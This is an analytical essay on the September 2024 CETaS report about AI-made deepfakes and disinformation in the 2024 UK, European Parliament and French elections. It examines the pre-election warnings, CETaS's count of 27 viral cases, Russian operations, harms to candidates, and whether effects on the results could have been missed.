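# The CETaS report of September 2024 on AI in the UK, European Parliament and French elections

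## What people warned AI would do to the 2024 elections

In September 2024 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, published a briefing paper on AI-made disinformation in that summer's European Parliament, French legislative and UK general elections. The institute is the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and its interest in elections comes from its work on defence and national security, as the paper's author, Sam Stockwell, explained in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, a January 2025 submission to a parliamentary committee. For the briefing paper, Stockwell counted 27 cases of such disinformation that had spread widely online and found no evidence that they had changed a result. Over the previous year, politicians, security agencies, technology executives and journalists had told voters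 to expect much worse.

### The elections and the technology

Voters in the 27 EU member states elected a new European Parliament between 6 and 9 June 2024. About 400 million people could vote (Borsari, *AI and disinformation*, 2024), and some 182 million did (Euronews, 2024). France elected its National Assembly in two rounds, on 30 June and 7 July, and the UK elected the 650 members of its House of Commons on 4 July. President Emmanuel Macron and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had both called their elections early. The engineers' professional body IET (2024) recorded that the announcements raised concern about how AI might affect the campaigns.

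Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, was new to all three electorates. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) pointed out that the UK had last held a general election in December 2019, before the November 2022 release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that made the technology familiar. The previous European and French votes, in 2019 and June 2022, also came before ChatGPT. *The threat to democracy that wasn't?* (McLoughlin, 2024) lists the image generator Midjourney and ElevenLabs' speech synthesis among the tools that reached the public between the 2019 and 2024 UK elections.

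A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Disinformation is false or misleading content that somebody spreads to deceive others. If there is no intent to deceive, it is called misinformation. An influence operation is an organised effort, often by a state, to shape a population's opinions covertly or deceptively.

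Technology and security experts had been describing deepfakes as a threat to elections since the mid to late 2010s, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), a US advocacy group. It attributes the concentrated attention in 2024 to the AI boom of 2023. The number of elections also contributed, since more than 60 countries held them in 2024.

### The case for alarm

The argument started from the claim that generative AI makes deception easier. Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler set it out in an October 2024 paper for the Munich Security Conference, although by then they thought that little had come of it. Someone who wanted to fake a photograph or a recording used to need editing software, the skill to use it and a command of the audience's language. Generative AI lowers each of those requirements, so more people can attempt the deception. It also makes fakes easier to distribute.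 Older networks of automated accounts, or bots, were often easy to detect because they behaved so mechanically, while AI-run accounts are less conspicuous. An operator can also fill a counterfeit news site with harmless AI-written articles and plant a deceptive story among them. The fakes had also become good enough that a viewer might not tell them from genuine material.

The more careful warnings distinguished scale from persuasion. In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* of campaigns that could be "highly scalable—and perhaps even highly persuasive". Cheap text leads more or less directly to scale, but it isn't necessarily persuasive. Personal targeting was supposed to make it so. *AI and Democracy* (2023), a University of Southampton paper, described bespoke chatbots that would fit their conversation to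 a voter's characteristics and refine the message as they went, at relatively low cost. By the summer of 2024, there was already some evidence against the idea that targeting would make messages more persuasive. Margetts (2024), in *The AI election that wasn't*, cites research in which messages that the language model GPT-4 tailored to their readers were no more persuasive than its best untailored message, however many personal attributes it used.

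A fake released just before a vote may not need to be subtle, however, and those warning about AI could cite Slovakia as an example. Days before the country's parliamentary election of September 2023, a deepfake recording appeared online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-EU party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Democracy Technologies recounts that fact-checkers quickly debunked it but people kept sharing it. Šimečka lost to a former prime minister whom critics accused of links with the Kremlin. This shows only that the defeat followed the recording, not that the recording caused it. Carr and Köhler call the defeat an upset but say the recording's part in it is uncertain.

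The second standard example is from January 2024, when up to 25,000 voters in New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary received a robocall, or automated call, in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Such a call only has to keep some people at home, which is easier than changing their opinion of a candidate. The deception came to light quickly, and those behind it faced fines and criminal charges. In the same month, deepfake videos in Taiwan promoted a "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. Microsoft traced the videos to a China-based operation and called them the first confirmed case of a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign election.

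TechInformed reported that fake clips of the Labour leader, Keir Starmer, had circulated in Britain since October 2023, that some had 1.5 million views, and that X had refused to take them down. Another fake recording imitated the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, making inflammatory remarks before the Remembrance weekend commemorations. Khan said that it had almost caused "serious disorder", which would be a harm separate from any effect on votes.

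### What the warnings predicted

People who said that AI threatened the 2024 elections could be making any of three predictions, each requiring different evidence: that it would change who won, disrupt the campaign, or leave voters unable to trust what they saw.

The warnings that come closest to predicting a changed result tend to be comparisons or statements about what could happen. Věra Jourová, the European Commission's vice-president for values and transparency, likened AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb". Carr and Köhler cite a Financial Times article of 28 February 2024 for the remark. She was describing how bad the harm could be, without saying how likely it was. Digital Watch reported in *EU concerned about deepfakes in elections* that she said on another occasion that a deepfake takes 30 minutes to make and that extensive use of deepfakes could undermine fair elections. That claim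 is conditional and hard to dispute. Industry figures gave similar warnings. Carr and Köhler quote a worry from the February 2024 launch of a technology companies' accord that AI could "sway elections". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns about AI and democracy at the start of that year, though Margetts thinks they had the next US election in mind.

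The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, made more exact forecasts, with a deadline and a degree of confidence. According to its own announcement, the centre assessed in its Annual Review of November 2023 that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) would "almost certainly be used to generate fabricated content", that hyper-realistic bots would make disinformation easier to spread, and that deepfake campaigns were likely to become more advanced before the next general election. These forecasts were modest, since a handful of fabricated posts would make the first one true and none of them was about who would win. Some of the press overstated them. City AM's *‘Election bot takeover’* asked whether bots and deepfakes could "steal" the election and presented that as the centre's warning, although it also quoted the centre as noting that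 paper ballots make British elections significantly harder to interfere with.

Predictions of a disrupted campaign were bolder. In December 2023 Brussels Signal's *Stand by for the GenAI elections* (2023) said that an unprepared Europe was about to see a "flood" of AI-generated political images and video. Jourová spoke of "a wave of disinformation", and on 18 April 2024 she told a conference in Brussels that attacks on European democracies "are coming every day", as Brussels Signal (2024) reported. Shortly before the June vote she said in an interview, "I expect these last days to be under intensive shooting", which the European Digital Media Observatory used as the title when it published the interview (2024). That is almost checkable, because she specified a period and predicted heavy attacks. But she gave no quantity, and her "shooting" covered all disinformation, with or without AI. Nobody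 had said how many items would make a flood either, so counting them could not settle whether it had come.

Other well-known statements did not forecast what would happen in any election. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked AI-generated misinformation and disinformation second among the risks most likely to cause "a crisis on a global scale" that year, but a high ranking did not mean that a crisis would occur. Nancy Gibbs, who directs Harvard's Shorenstein Center on media and politics, said in October 2023 that history would look back on 2024 as the first AI election, according to Harvard Magazine (2023). The most extreme phrases were those that the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) collected from the earliest predictions, including "tech-enabled Armageddon".

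Warnings about trust were quieter and in some ways better thought out. Full Fact (2024), a British fact-checking charity, warned that generative AI made misinformation cheap, easy and quick to spread, and so plausible that nobody could quickly judge what was real. It wanted politicians to act before the election, ahead of any public concern about legitimacy. A related worry, called the liar's dividend, is that once people know convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Carr and Köhler cite an Indian candidate who said that a clip of him criticising his own party was a deepfake, although independent fact-checkers found it authentic. This can damage trust even if no seats change hands. Surveys could in principle detect the damage, given a baseline from before the campaign and a definition of how large a fall in trust would count.

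### What the public expected

By the start of the UK campaign most people shared the worry. In *Behind the Deepfake*, Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,403 UK adults between 31 May and 5 June 2024, and 87.4% said they were very or somewhat concerned about deepfakes affecting election results, including 54.7% who were very concerned. News reports often repeated the 87.4% figure, but the survey item was "Impacting election results or manipulating the political process", so the figure also includes anyone concerned only about the second. Respondents were also worried about nearly everything else on the list. Concern was higher for child sexual abuse material (94.3%), distrust in information (92.1%) and fraud (89.4%).

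The same survey measured how many people had come across a political deepfake. Sippy and colleagues showed respondents descriptions of six that had circulated in the UK, such as the audio of Starmer swearing at staff, mixed with five the researchers had invented. On average, 9.1% said they had come across the real ones, and 3.5% said the same of the invented ones. The difference, which the researchers give as 5.7% after rounding, is their estimate of true recall. It depends on people knowing and remembering what they saw, so it may be too high or too low. Still, the gap between 87.4% and 5.7% is so wide that personal experience of these fakes can hardly explain the fear.

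On 31 May, YouGov (2024) asked 4,726 adults in Great Britain how much impact attempts to use deepfake videos of politicians were likely to have on the general election. Some 49% expected a great deal or a fair amount. That is far fewer than the 87.4%, as one would expect, since YouGov asked for a prediction and people can worry about things they think unlikely. The phrase "impact on the general election" again leaves unclear whether respondents pictured a different winner or only an uglier campaign.

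### CETaS's own warning of May 2024

On 29 May, two days before that poll, CETaS had published *AI-Enabled Influence Operations: The Threat to the UK General Election*, by Stockwell, Megan Hughes, Phil Swatton and Katie Bishop. Its tone was calmer than Jourová's. According to Horton (2024), in *Time running out to counter AI threats before election*, the researchers found examples of AI-enabled interference in just 19 of 112 national elections, and limited evidence that AI had ever stopped an expected winner from winning. Horton's fuller wording shows that the 112 included votes still to come in 2024, though press reports often described them as elections since January 2023. The implied rate of 17% therefore understates how often interference had turned up in elections that had already happened. But one example was apparently enough to put a country among the 19, so the figure is a poor guide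 to how much interference there was.

*Ticking Time Bomb* (Stockwell and Babuta, 2024), an article that accompanied the paper, pointed to other dangers: voters' confusion over whether content was real, deepfakes that stirred up hatred of politicians and threatened their safety, and politicians who exploited AI disinformation for gain. TechInformed reported that examples of misuse were scarce, but that the mainstream media often amplified them and so inflated public anxiety.

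The paper also sorted threats by target. Some aimed at voters' attitudes and behaviour, some at the quality of information around the election, and some at the systems and officials that run it, for instance through AI-written phishing emails. A timeline, which the researchers based on recent elections and the academic literature, set out when each might appear. Horton gives these examples:

| Period | Threats on the CETaS timeline |
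|---|---|
| Before polling day | Attacks on a candidate's reputation; false claims that a candidate has withdrawn; content to shape attitudes on an issue; deceptive political adverts |
| During polling | Deepfake attacks; false information about how, where and when to vote; AI-generated sources such as fake news articles |
| After polling day | Claims of victory before the results are out; deepfakes and bots alleging election fraud |

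This warning was more useful than most because each entry names a form of content and a window of time, so anyone watching the campaign could check whether it appeared. The level of confidence also varied. In Horton's summary, the first group "could" happen, while the polling-day threats were "likely to circulate".

With five weeks left, the researchers called on Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the Electoral Commission, which oversees elections, to issue guidelines and seek voluntary agreements from the parties on their use of AI, including clear labels on AI-generated election material. They argued that electoral law was ambiguous about AI and that a campaign might, for example, use ChatGPT to fabricate endorsements. They wanted guidance for journalists on how to report suspected fakes, especially on polling day, when broadcasting restrictions apply. They also proposed that government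 election-security teams rehearse their response to a deepfake of a candidate and keep a live repository of AI-made material from recent and upcoming elections. Alexander Babuta, the director of CETaS, said that "we shouldn't overplay the idea that our elections are no longer secure", but that this was the moment to act. CETaS had already planned a second paper for September, and its researchers monitored the three campaigns through June and July.

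## What the CETaS report found, and how

*AI-Enabled Influence Operations: Threat Analysis of the 2024 UK and European Elections*, the September paper by Stockwell and his colleagues, lists 27 cases that somebody had noticed and reported publicly, so the meaning of the total depends on how they collected the cases.

### How CETaS counted

Stockwell told Parliament that, for the UK election, CETaS "closely monitored open-source literature discussing AI applications", where open-source means publicly available. The sources in the footnotes to his evidence include investigations by the BBC, Channel 4 News and the Australian broadcaster ABC, articles in the Independent, and a blog post by Full Fact. The researchers collected suspected uses of AI from reports like these, kept those they could confirm, and counted how many of those had gone viral. A news organisation had already largely confirmed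 each of the best-known British cases. The researchers then looked at who had made and shared the content and how people had reacted to it, partly by reading the comments underneath.

It is less clear what made a case viral. Stockwell gave Parliament no minimum number of views or shares. Press coverage of the paper doesn't give one either, including Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* and Biometric Update's *Turing research discounts deepfake influence on elections as govts ramp up regulation* (2024). Without a threshold, two people working from the same reports could reach different totals, for example if only one of them counted a clip with 50,000 views.

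The dates are slightly uncertain too. IET dates the analysis to June and July 2024, which would leave out about the first ten days of the UK campaign, since Sunak called the election on 22 May. But the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records Stockwell telling MPs that the UK figure covered "the whole campaign period". Either way, the count leaves out several of the most famous British fakes, including the recordings of Starmer and Khan from autumn 2023.

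The researchers counted 16 confirmed viral cases in the UK campaign and 11 in the European and French elections combined. In Britain that is roughly one new case every three days. Shortly before the paper came out, Stockwell had called the British total "only a handful" and contrasted it with fears of a "tsunami" in *AI disinformation* (2024), an article for The Strategist, an Australian policy website. The figure of 11 is harder to interpret because it does not separate the French vote from the European one, and it is lower than the British figure even though it covers 27 countries. There may have been less AI-made deception on the Continent, or a British team working from public reports may have seen less of it.

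CETaS counted "AI disinformation or deepfakes", a broader category than disinformation alone. A deepfake made as a joke, with no intent to deceive, could be among the 27 if it spread widely. The number of deliberate deceptions is therefore probably lower than 27.

### The wording of the main finding

The Turing Institute's press release said, in the sentence most people saw, that the researchers had "no evidence that AI enabled misinformation meaningfully impacted" the results of these elections. *BCS’ Response to the Speaker’s Conference* (Penketh, 2025), a submission from the UK's professional body for computing, quotes this sentence.

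This is a statement about evidence. Suppose a candidate lost by 50 votes in a constituency where a deepfake of her had circulated. Researchers who knew how often people had watched the clip, but not why anyone had voted as they did, would have no evidence either way about whether it changed the result. Some of the coverage made a stronger claim than CETaS had. Fabbri (2024), in *AI Disinformation Had No Impact On 2024 European Elections, Report Finds*, wrote that AI "had no effect on European election outcomes".

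CETaS worded its finding in different ways. Muffett, in *Alan Turing Institute*, reproduces a post on X in which the institute reported "a lack of evidence" of "a measurable impact". In November 2024 the centre restated its earlier result as "no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably altered an election result", in a passage that appears in *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), a review by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. By January 2025 Stockwell was writing of "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful impact, but in reference to elections across the whole of 2024.

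The versions differ slightly in meaning, though none amounts to a finding that AI had no effect. A meaningful effect is one that matters, while a measurable effect is one that researchers could detect with the available data. Fifty votes in a close seat would matter a great deal but would be almost impossible to measure. "No conclusive evidence" is weaker than "no evidence" because it allows for some indications of an effect that fall short of proof. Stockwell does not describe any such indications, so the word "conclusive" may only reflect caution.

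### Why the content seemed to matter so little

Stockwell offered two explanations. The first was that AI accounted for little misleading content compared with older forms, such as false statements by politicians or social media influencers. The second was that people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with the message, so the fakes hardened partisan divisions rather than swaying undecided voters.

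Some independent evidence supports the claim about scarcity. In 2024 Marianna Spring, a BBC correspondent, ran social media accounts for fictional voters, based on survey research, to see what the platforms would show them. She told the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee that she had come across quite a lot of disinformation at a local level, often about particular candidates, as well as hateful content and conspiracy theories. Neither she nor Stockwell gave Parliament a figure for ordinary falsehoods to compare with his 16, though nobody who followed the campaign seems to have thought such falsehoods were rare.

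Much of the automated activity also used older methods. The Strategist describes investigations that found signs of bot accounts stirring up division over immigration and other contested issues. Some of these accounts pushed the Kremlin's line on Ukraine and may have been linked to Russia. A few circulated AI-made material, but most relied on astroturfing, in which an operator uses many fake or automated accounts to make a policy or candidate look more popular than it is, for instance by posting thousands of comments. Stockwell concluded that influencers and the platforms' recommendation algorithms had caused more trouble than new AI tools.

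In his 2026 testimony he added that people see so much material over the weeks of a campaign that "just one deep fake alone is probably not enough" to change their behaviour, although a steady supply might do more. He cited his Turing colleagues' finding that about 6% of people could recall a specific political deepfake. That figure appears to come from the survey by Sippy and colleagues, which ended a month before polling day. If so, the respondents were mostly remembering fakes from before the campaign, and the 6% is weak evidence of how many people saw the 16 cases.

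Stockwell's argument that the audience already agreed with the material is a reasonable one about persuasion, since a Conservative who enjoys a fake clip of a Labour politician was not going to vote Labour anyway. But elections also depend on turnout, and material that angers a party's existing supporters might get more of them to vote. Stockwell does not address that possibility. The explanation also depends on what researchers can learn about an audience, and people who watch a clip without commenting or sharing leave very little evidence.

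### Hoaxes, smears and scams in Britain

Most of the viral misleading AI content in the UK came from members of the public, according to The Strategist. It included deepfakes in which candidates seemed to make controversial statements they had never made. Many of the people responsible said they were being satirical or "trolling" (trying to provoke a reaction). Others may have wanted to help their party or been fed up with conventional campaigning. The claims of satire and trolling are self-reported, and people caught by a journalist faking a politician's voice have an obvious reason to say they were joking.

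In June 2024 a video appeared to show Wes Streeting, then Labour's shadow health secretary, insulting his colleague Diane Abbott. Coupland (2024), in *CPS warns of UK’s ‘first deepfake election’*, written for the think tank the Centre for Policy Studies, used it as an example of the deepfakes that had begun to appear in the preceding weeks. The BBC report that Stockwell cites, from 7 June, described a "deepfake smear network on X" with several victims, including Streeting. Stockwell treats this as domestic activity by users who made fakes of politicians to troll others and derail discussions, and ran fake accounts to amplify the party they preferred. A network of people who reinforce one another's posts is still more organised than an individual troll, even if each member means the posts as jokes.

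The best-known British precedent also came from shitposting culture, in which people post crude or absurd material to provoke others. Generative AI lets them do this in a politician's own voice. According to UK Election Analysis' *Shitposting meets Generative Artificial Intelligence and ‘deep fakes’*, a user called "El Borto" released the fake Starmer recording during the Labour conference of October 2023. In it, Starmer seems to swear at an aide over a forgotten iPad, and several news sites picked it up.

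Fraudsters used the same technology to get people's money. In January 2024 the research firm Fenimore Harper found more than 100 deepfakes of Sunak running as paid adverts on Meta's platforms, according to the firm's *£100 for 10 Hours of Misinformation*. The scam relied on the prime minister's authority. These adverts ran months before the election, but during the campaign McLoughlin found deepfakes of both Sunak and Starmer in Facebook's public library of adverts. Such scams are not meant to influence votes, but they use a party leader's face while people are deciding whom to trust with the government.

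### Russian operations

Stockwell attributes two British cases to Russia. In one, networks that he links to the Russian government ran Facebook pages and used xenophobic AI-generated images to spread pro-Kremlin positions among British voters. He relies on an investigation by Australia's ABC, which was a little more guarded in its headline of 29 June, writing that its analysis "points to" a foreign interference operation. Attributing such pages is difficult because people with no connection to the Russian government can also repeat its arguments.

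The other operation, CopyCop, had strong connections to a Russian-affiliated disinformation network called Doppelganger. According to The Strategist, the operators pasted genuine news stories into AI chatbots and had them rewritten to serve the network's aims of confusing the British public about the war in Ukraine and weakening support for military aid. This saves a propagandist most of the work, since the original story already supplies the facts, the structure and a plausible tone.

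But the operators carelessly left the prompts they had typed into the chatbot in many of the articles. Stockwell told the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee that one prompt amounted to a reminder that Russia was good and Ukraine bad. Such articles attracted little engagement by themselves, but some Russian media influencers shared them with channels that had tens of thousands of users, often concealing their source. Stockwell calls this "information laundering", because each repost makes a story harder to trace and makes it look more like ordinary news.

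CopyCop confirms the forecast that hostile states would use language models to fabricate articles, but it is better evidence of their intent than of their success. The prompts left in the articles suggest that nobody read the output before publication, a mistake that is easy to correct. In 2026 Stockwell told MPs that Russian-linked groups were still experimenting and that he expected more sophisticated attempts at the next general election.

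### AI in the French parties' own campaigns

In France, political parties were behind some of the notable uses of AI. DFRLab's *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024), published on 11 June, two days after the vote, names Marine Le Pen's Rassemblement National as one of these parties. Before the election, the party had created a website for petitions, "L'Europe sans eux" ("Europe without them"), which DFRLab describes as part of the far right's Eurosceptic messaging. A code of conduct for the European campaign already covered the use of AI and was meant to give citizens a way to report misuse, but it was voluntary, and its drafters acknowledged that it did not change existing law.

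Voters may mistake an AI-generated picture of an invented scene for a photograph, even though it is not a deepfake. Fabbri reports that Stockwell criticised politicians for using AI in campaign adverts without proper labels, saying this encouraged dishonest practices. Parties are also easier to hold to account than anonymous users because they are identifiable and have a reputation.

DGAP's *France*, a study by the German Council on Foreign Relations based on 482 news articles, describes a wider mix in the country's two elections, including parody, attempts at foreign interference and the use of AI to profile voters. A count of viral content would not normally pick up profiling, because using AI to decide whom to contact produces nothing to post.

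### Harms apart from the results

CETaS was much less reassuring about harm to people and to public debate. The clearest case is deepfake pornography of leading British politicians, which Channel 4 News reported on 1 July, three days before the UK vote. Stockwell's evidence concerns the women targeted, many of whom said they felt distressed or "sick". He warned that women might become less willing to stand for office if such cases continued. This is a prediction, and testing it would require asking people who had considered standing and decided against it.

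Stockwell also saw online harassment rise against other people depicted in deepfakes, and he later told MPs that some of the comments were violent. It is easier to link a deepfake to harassment than to how people voted, because the abuse appears beneath the fake or soon after it and often refers to what the politician supposedly said.

The researchers also found people who could no longer tell what was real. Commenters on political posts asked how they could tell whether something was a deepfake, and some remained unsure even after others had debunked it. Carter notes that voters also mistook legitimate political content for AI-made material. Realistic parody added to the confusion, because jokes containing misleading claims reach people who don't know they are jokes. The comments show that this confusion existed but not how common it was, and confused people are probably more likely to comment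 than others.

Mark Matlock was a real candidate who stood for Reform UK in Clapham and Brixton Hill, a safe Labour seat in London, but people online decided that he did not exist. His profile picture looked as if it had been edited with AI. McLoughlin mentions that the party's candidate in that seat used an AI image and that a post blamed a lack of photographers. This was one of several cases in which candidates with little money and no real chance of winning used AI to look more credible. After the election, Matlock told the Independent, "I am not AI", and the BBC debunked a wider theory about fake Reform candidates, but he still received online abuse.

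Stockwell blames the Matlock affair on "persistent overspeculation and hyperbole" about AI and elections. That is probably part of the explanation, though the edited picture also helped start the rumour. The case raises a problem for anyone who issues warnings about AI, including CETaS. Telling voters that convincing fakes are everywhere may make them more careful, but it also gives them a reason to doubt that a real candidate exists.

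### Useful applications and recommendations

CETaS recorded some uses of AI that it thought good for democracy. Full Fact used AI to sort through politicians' claims and pick out the misleading ones that most urgently needed checking, so that human fact-checkers could start with those. Climate campaigners made a spoof of the BBC debate programme *Question Time* with a deepfake of its presenter, Fiona Bruce, to complain that the election debates were neglecting the environment. They labelled their parodies clearly, unlike the satirical clips that misled people.

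A candidate in Brighton campaigned through a chatbot called "AI Steve". It recorded questions from the public, and volunteers helped turn these into policy proposals for his manifesto. Stockwell presents this as an experiment in bringing voters and candidates closer together. He gives no evidence that it did so, or that the *Question Time* spoof changed the debates, so the benefits are as hard to measure as the supposed effects on votes. The case for Full Fact's triage is the strongest, because its value lies in saving time rather than in changing minds.

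According to Fabbri, Stockwell asked legal and regulatory bodies in the September paper to respond to AI disinformation while protecting free speech, and again called for clear labels on AI-generated political content. In The Strategist, he also called on platforms to work with fact-checkers to catch deceptive material before it went viral, and to run red-teaming exercises, in which a friendly team imitates an attacker to expose weaknesses. CETaS left its long-term proposals for a third paper in November. In that paper, Carter reported, the researchers asked for rules requiring platforms to provide data on harmful disinformation campaigns. Such data would help researchers count cases without waiting for a journalist to find each one.

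By January 2025 Stockwell had developed the proposal on labels into a recommendation to amend section 54 of the Elections Act 2022, so that edited campaign adverts would carry a record of who had changed them and how. The act requires an imprint telling voters that online campaign material is digital content made for an election, but it does not require campaigners to disclose that they have edited the material, with AI or otherwise. He also asked the Ministry of Justice to review whether electoral law was adequate, and the government to look for gaps in the powers of Ofcom and the Electoral Commission.

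Such a rule would suit the unlabelled adverts that politicians had used. It would do less about the British cases. Most of those came from ordinary users, and someone who fakes a politician's voice to make trouble is unlikely to attach a record of having done so. Watermarks that AI companies embed in their output might help catch some of these people, but Penketh cites University of Maryland research showing that some watermarks can be destroyed and replaced with false ones. CETaS's remaining advice is mainly to slow the spread of such material and teach people to recognise it.

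## Could an effect on the results have been missed?

Nobody can directly check whether AI-made fakes changed an election result, because nobody can observe what the result would have been without them. Stockwell instead reasoned from the small number of viral fakes and their mostly like-minded audiences. He worded his conclusion carefully in The Strategist, writing that there was no evidence the British examples had "swayed any large number of votes".

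### Fakes that nobody reported

People who receive a clip in a private WhatsApp group may never report it, and CETaS could not count unreported clips. AI-written text is even harder to spot. If CopyCop's operators had removed their prompts, their articles would have looked much like other partisan news stories. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security compiled a worldwide count of AI interference for *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025) and judged that its total was almost certainly too low, partly because text from language models is so hard to tell from human writing.

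However, a fake that reaches enough people to matter nationally is unlikely to stay private. A party will usually hear about a false recording of its leader and deny it, and in the summer of 2024 several news organisations were looking for such recordings. This argument is strong for audio and video of well-known politicians but weak for text, because nobody has a reason to complain about an ordinary-looking comment, and ten thousand comments could together have an effect without any one of them going viral.

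But propagandists could already get such comments from paid writers or crude bots, so AI's effect depends on how much it added. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that the covert networks Meta caught had made "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains" with generative AI. His statement does not cover networks that Meta failed to catch.

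### People who watched without sharing

The claim about like-minded audiences has a similar weakness, because people who view posts without responding to them leave little trace. According to UK Election Analysis, faked images of the Liberal Democrat leader, Jo Swinson, boasting about killing squirrels went viral before the 2019 election. Some of the people who saw them were presumably undecided.

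Stockwell could reply that platforms choose posts largely by what each user has liked before, so most people who see a partisan fake are probably partisans too. Only the platforms can check this, because they know how many accounts played a clip, roughly where those accounts were and what else they followed. Outside researchers mostly don't have this data, and Stockwell (2025), in *Lessons Learned*, described their need for it as urgent.

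Better data would show who saw a fake but not how they voted, since the ballot is secret. No agreed method exists for estimating how exposure changed votes. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence*, a British study of state campaigns such as Doppelganger, sets out only the "building blocks" of one. But missing data isn't evidence that there was an effect, and it is more useful to ask how large an effect could plausibly have been.

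### A worked example

Suppose that 1 million British voters see a fake, that 10% of them are undecided, and that the fake changes the votes of 2% of the undecided. These percentages are illustrative and do not come from any study. The number of changed votes is

1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 2,000,

or about three in each of the 650 constituencies if the viewers are spread evenly across the country.

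Labour beat the Conservatives by about ten percentage points. The Conservatives took 23.7% of the vote, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *General Election in numbers*. The UK Parliament's *Results for a UK general election on 4 July 2024 Map* gives 28,809,340 valid votes, so Labour's margin was about 2.9 million. Each switch from Labour to the Conservatives would narrow the gap by two votes, so if all 2,000 voters switched, it would narrow by 4,000. Closing it would take about 1.4 million switches. If one in every 500 viewers switched, the fake would need an audience of about 720 million, roughly 15 times the British electorate.

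An effect on a single seat could more easily have been missed. The House of Commons Library's *A large rise in marginal seats* counts 46 seats with a margin below 2%, including Hendon, in London, which Labour won by 15 votes, and Poole, which it won by 18. Three votes would not have changed the result in any of them, but eight voters switching from Labour to the Conservatives would have reversed it in Hendon. At the rates in the example, a fake would produce eight switches if 4,000 local voters saw it, or about one in 18 in an average constituency. Few people would call a clip with 4,000 views viral, so CETaS would probably have left it out even if someone had reported it.

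There is no sign that such a clip circulated in Hendon, and the weather or one more evening of canvassing could also have decided a contest that close. Still, an undetected effect is most likely in close contests like this one. In his evidence to Parliament, Stockwell warned that somebody could use fake recordings to sway marginal seats. He thought the risk was greater in local and regional elections than in national ones, because voters may be more open-minded about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers and election-security officials are watching.

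If each of the 16 British cases had reached a million different voters and moved 2,000 votes from Labour to the Conservatives, the total would be 32,000 votes, or 49 per seat. That would have reversed the results in Hendon and Poole but come nowhere near changing the government. Even these assumptions are generous, since the fakes had different targets and some had little to do with party choice.

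### Results compared with polls

CETaS had used another test in its May 2024 paper, comparing election results with polling data. TechInformed reported that the researchers found no clear evidence of a significant difference. The idea is that if a fake had changed the outcome of an election, the result should have differed from the polls.

Comparing the result with the polls can detect only a large effect that comes late. Suppose a deepfake lowers a party's support by two points three weeks before the vote. Later polls will already reflect that drop, so the result will match them and the researcher will see nothing unusual. Polls can show how people would have voted without the deepfake only if it appears after the last poll.

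Polls are also often wrong by far more than any plausible AI effect. The British Polling Council's *The performance of the polls in the 2024 general election* lists final British polls that put Labour ahead by 19 points (Savanta), 18 (We Think and Survation) and 15 (JL Partners). The real margin was about ten, so even the closest of these four was five points out. Five points is about 1.4 million votes, compared with 4,000 in the worked example. In the British Polling Council's *Polling Lessons from 2024*, the industry acknowledged its largest overestimate of Labour since 1979. The Independent's *The pollsters predicted a Labour landslide*, an opinion piece, called this the pollsters' worst collective performance since 1992 and suggested that the reaction was muted only because they had named the right winner.

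British polls have tended to overstate Labour's support since long before generative AI. That tendency is enough to explain why Labour fell short of its polling, so there is no need to attribute the gap to deepfakes of Starmer and Streeting.

The test would have raised an even bigger false alarm in France. *Les Français et les élections législatives* (2024), a survey that the polling company Elabe published two days before the first round, projected 260 to 295 seats for Rassemblement National and its allies, with 289 needed for a majority. They won 143, as the regional news site Dijon Actualités reported, and finished third.

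Most of the drop happened because many left-wing and centrist candidates withdrew between the rounds so that voters opposed to Rassemblement National could unite behind a single opponent. Le Grand Continent's *Législatives : le RN n’obtiendrait pas une majorité absolue* reported the first projection to take the withdrawals into account, which no longer gave the party a majority. A second-round projection from Toluna gave the party 190 to 220 seats, with a reminder that the figures were not a prediction. So about 70 seats of the drop had already appeared in the projections before anyone voted in the second round.

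The remaining shortfall was at least 47 seats and depended on what people did when their own candidate was no longer standing. Le Grand Continent cites a survey in which 54% of left-wing voters said they would abstain if the choice were between Macron's alliance and Rassemblement National. If some of them voted after all, they could have cost Rassemblement National many close seats. Fakes may also have moved some votes, but the size of the shortfall is not evidence that they did.

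### What other investigators found

Several organisations looked at how much AI-made content there was in the same elections. None of them measured votes, but their findings can be used to test Stockwell's premise that there was little of it.

The best-known figure is Meta's. Clegg wrote that during the year's major elections, including all three that CETaS studied, AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms. That total includes misinformation on every subject, so AI content's share of election misinformation could be higher. The figure is also based on fact-checkers' ratings rather than views, so a fake that a million people saw may count no more than one that hardly anyone saw.

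It also depends on somebody recognising the content. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, examined a sample of AI-made images on Facebook. None carried an AI label, and its researchers could find no clear way for users to report such images. Clegg himself said that some influence operations had moved much of their activity to platforms with fewer safeguards, and mentioned X and Telegram. A low share on Facebook is weak evidence of a low share on those platforms. ISD's *Platforms fail to label and remove AI-generated and manipulated election content* found that unlabelled posts of one AI-made video of Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, had more than 1.6 million views in total on X.

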